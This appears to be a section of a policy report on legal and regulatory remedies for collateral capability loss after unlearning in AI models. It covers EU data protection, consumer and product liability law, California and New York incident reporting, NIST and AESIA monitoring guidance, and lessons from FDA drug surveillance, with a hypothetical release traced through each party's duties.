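The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure and also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and correct errors without delay. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act leaves these rules unchanged. Whether they apply to a model's weights depends on the case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

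These rules matter when the damage concerns people, though not when it concerns a subject like measles. If an unlearned model has forgotten a politician's career and invents a new one, the politician can demand a correction. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so such an invention might count as a serious incident even without physical harm. Someone whose details vanish from the model has little to claim. The GDPR requires protection of personal data against accidental loss, and a lawyer could try to apply that to unlearning, but the rule exists to protect people from the consequences of losing records they depend on. It gives no one a right to appear in a chatbot's answers, so people who share a blocked name, as in the ChatGPT case, have no obvious remedy.

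EU consumer law may be the most direct protection for ordinary users. A 2019 directive on digital services lets a company change a continuing service only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must tell consumers in advance, and they can end the contract free of charge. Consumers have these rights even if the change injures no one. But a company can't announce damage it hasn't found, and a subscriber would have to show that losing help with ordinary virology questions is more than a minor loss.

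People who are harmed may also seek compensation. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers defects that arise from updates under the manufacturer's control. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble says that information isn't a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or just bad information. The victim's main difficulty would again be proving what the assistant said and that it led to the harm.

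### State laws in the United States

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and the law has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

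The measles answer would not qualify, even if someone died. California's definition covers events such as injuries resulting from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrong answer that harms one family at a time doesn't fit any of these categories.

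New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but also focuses on severe harm. California doesn't require an outside audit either. Large developers there must publish how much they used third-party evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, so auditing ordinary abilities is voluntary.

### Official guidance on monitoring

Public bodies recommend more than these laws require. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends monitoring how a system behaves in production, and plans for post-deployment monitoring that include user feedback, incident response, recovery and change management. A provider that applied this to unlearning would have a reason to track lost abilities in any product, including a general assistant, but the framework doesn't specify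 how.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, gives more concrete guidance. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, its guide for high-risk systems describes software that records indicators of how a system is working and raises an alert when they change. The guide also recommends periodic accuracy tests, basic training for the people who supervise the system, and a contingency plan. Continuous indicators would suit detecting a sudden rise in refusals after a release, while periodic tests could catch fluent wrong answers. How well either works depends on which subjects the provider measures.

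Regulators also want to compare incidents across countries. The European Commission (2025) aims in its draft guidance to align reporting with the OECD's framework. A shared format would help only if it had a field for the cause of an incident. If reports recorded whether and why a provider had recently changed the model's weights, a regulator could look for a pattern across unlearned models.

### What drug and device surveillance adds

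Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. Trials of a new drug may include a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 usually appears only after millions have taken the drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines two kinds of evidence to find such side effects.

The first is reports. Doctors and patients may report suspected side effects voluntarily, and manufacturers must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. The FDA can't calculate a rate from these, because it doesn't know how many cases go unreported. Analysts instead ask whether a reaction makes up an unusual share of a drug's reports, using the proportional reporting ratio:

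PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug with the reaction, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. The counts c and d are the same two numbers for all other drugs. Analysts often look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases.

A provider could use the same calculation on complaints. Suppose 12 of 400 complaints about the unlearned model concern infectious diseases, compared with 30 of 10,000 about the previous version. The ratio is 0.03 / 0.003 = 10, which would justify a closer look even though nobody knows how many affected users didn't complain. As in medicine, the ratio can be misleading because a news story about one failure prompts more people to report it.

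Active searches don't require anyone to suspect a problem first. The FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law, sends the same query to insurers and health systems that hold patients' records. Each runs the query on its own data and returns only summary counts. The FDA can then compare, for example, heart attacks among patients who took one drug with those among patients who took another.

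Several researchers have proposed learning from such systems. Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (2023), for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons for AI from the FDA's oversight. Stein, Dunlop and Bernardi argued in a 2024 paper that governments should combine data on AI use with data on incidents, as happens in other industries. To apply this to unlearning, a regulator could ask several providers for their failure rates in conversations about infectious diseases before and after their latest updates. Each provider would sort its own conversations and return only counts, so no user's chat would leave the company.

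The comparison with medicine fails in several ways:

- **Stability.** Every tablet of an approved drug is the same, so evidence accumulates for years. A hosted model may change every few weeks, and complaints about one version may say little about the next.
- **Independent records.** Sentinel works because hospitals and insurers record both the drug and the illness. No similar record links an AI answer to what the user did next, and the provider holds nearly all the evidence about its own product.
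- **The type of harm.** A side effect is usually something new that happens to a patient. With collateral damage, the user misses out on correct help they would have had before, which is difficult to recognise as an injury.
- **Repeatability.** This difference favours AI. Nobody can give the same patient both treatments under identical conditions, but a provider can run the same question through the old and new models thousands of times.

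The FDA's rules for AI in medical devices could be a model for unlearning. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software, the tests for each change and the limits it must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. A similar plan for unlearning could include the limits that Xu and colleagues want developers to declare in advance, such as a maximum for changes outside the target.

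### One release through the roles

Suppose that in January 2028, after the rules for listed uses have started to apply, a company releases its assistant after unlearning dangerous virology from the underlying model, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. With the company's permission, a software firm builds a new emergency-call tool on the model and sells it to an ambulance service. In the table, "required" means required by EU law.

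| Step | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the old and new assistants on ordinary subjects near the removed one | Provider | Only proposed, by researchers |
| Tell business customers about the model's capabilities and limitations | Provider | Required |
| Test the accuracy of the emergency-call tool before selling it | Business customer (software firm) | Required |
| Monitor the tool's accuracy after the sale and correct it if it falls short | Business customer (software firm) | Required |
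| Monitor the general assistant for lost abilities | Provider | Recommended in general terms, by NIST |
| Watch the tool in use and tell the software firm about risks or serious incidents | Business customer (ambulance service) | Required |
| Report a wrong answer from the assistant | User | Voluntary |
| Compare the unlearned model with the original | Outside auditor | Only proposed, unless the AI Office orders an investigation |
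| Report serious harm or death linked to the tool | Business customer (software firm) | Required |
| Report serious harm or death linked to the assistant | Provider | Required |
| Act on a report about the tool within seven days | Regulator | Required |
| Send the same query about lost abilities to several providers | Regulator | Only proposed |

The software firm has stronger duties than the company that caused the damage, but it is less able to find out what happened. It can detect that the tool has become less accurate, but it doesn't have the original model and can't undo the unlearning. The law requires the firm and its model supplier to have a written agreement covering the information and technical access the firm needs. The firm would be wise to ask for notice of every change to the weights, a period when both versions are available, and the right to stay on the old one while it tests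 the new one. It has to negotiate those terms, and a small firm may not get them.

Anyone, including users, who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. A parent who complained only that the assistant was wrong about measles would probably fail, because being wrong doesn't break the Act. A complaint that a high-risk tool had become inaccurate and that its provider wasn't monitoring it would be much more likely to succeed.

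Which regulator is responsible depends on who built the product. National authorities supervise the software firm's tool. If the company had built the tool on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it instead. The office could inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, and order the company to explain its systems and to keep data and documents. If the company had unlearned the material because of an erasure request, an order to keep data might conflict with its duty to delete the old weights. The GDPR allows an exception where another law requires the data, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would cover a whole model kept as evidence.
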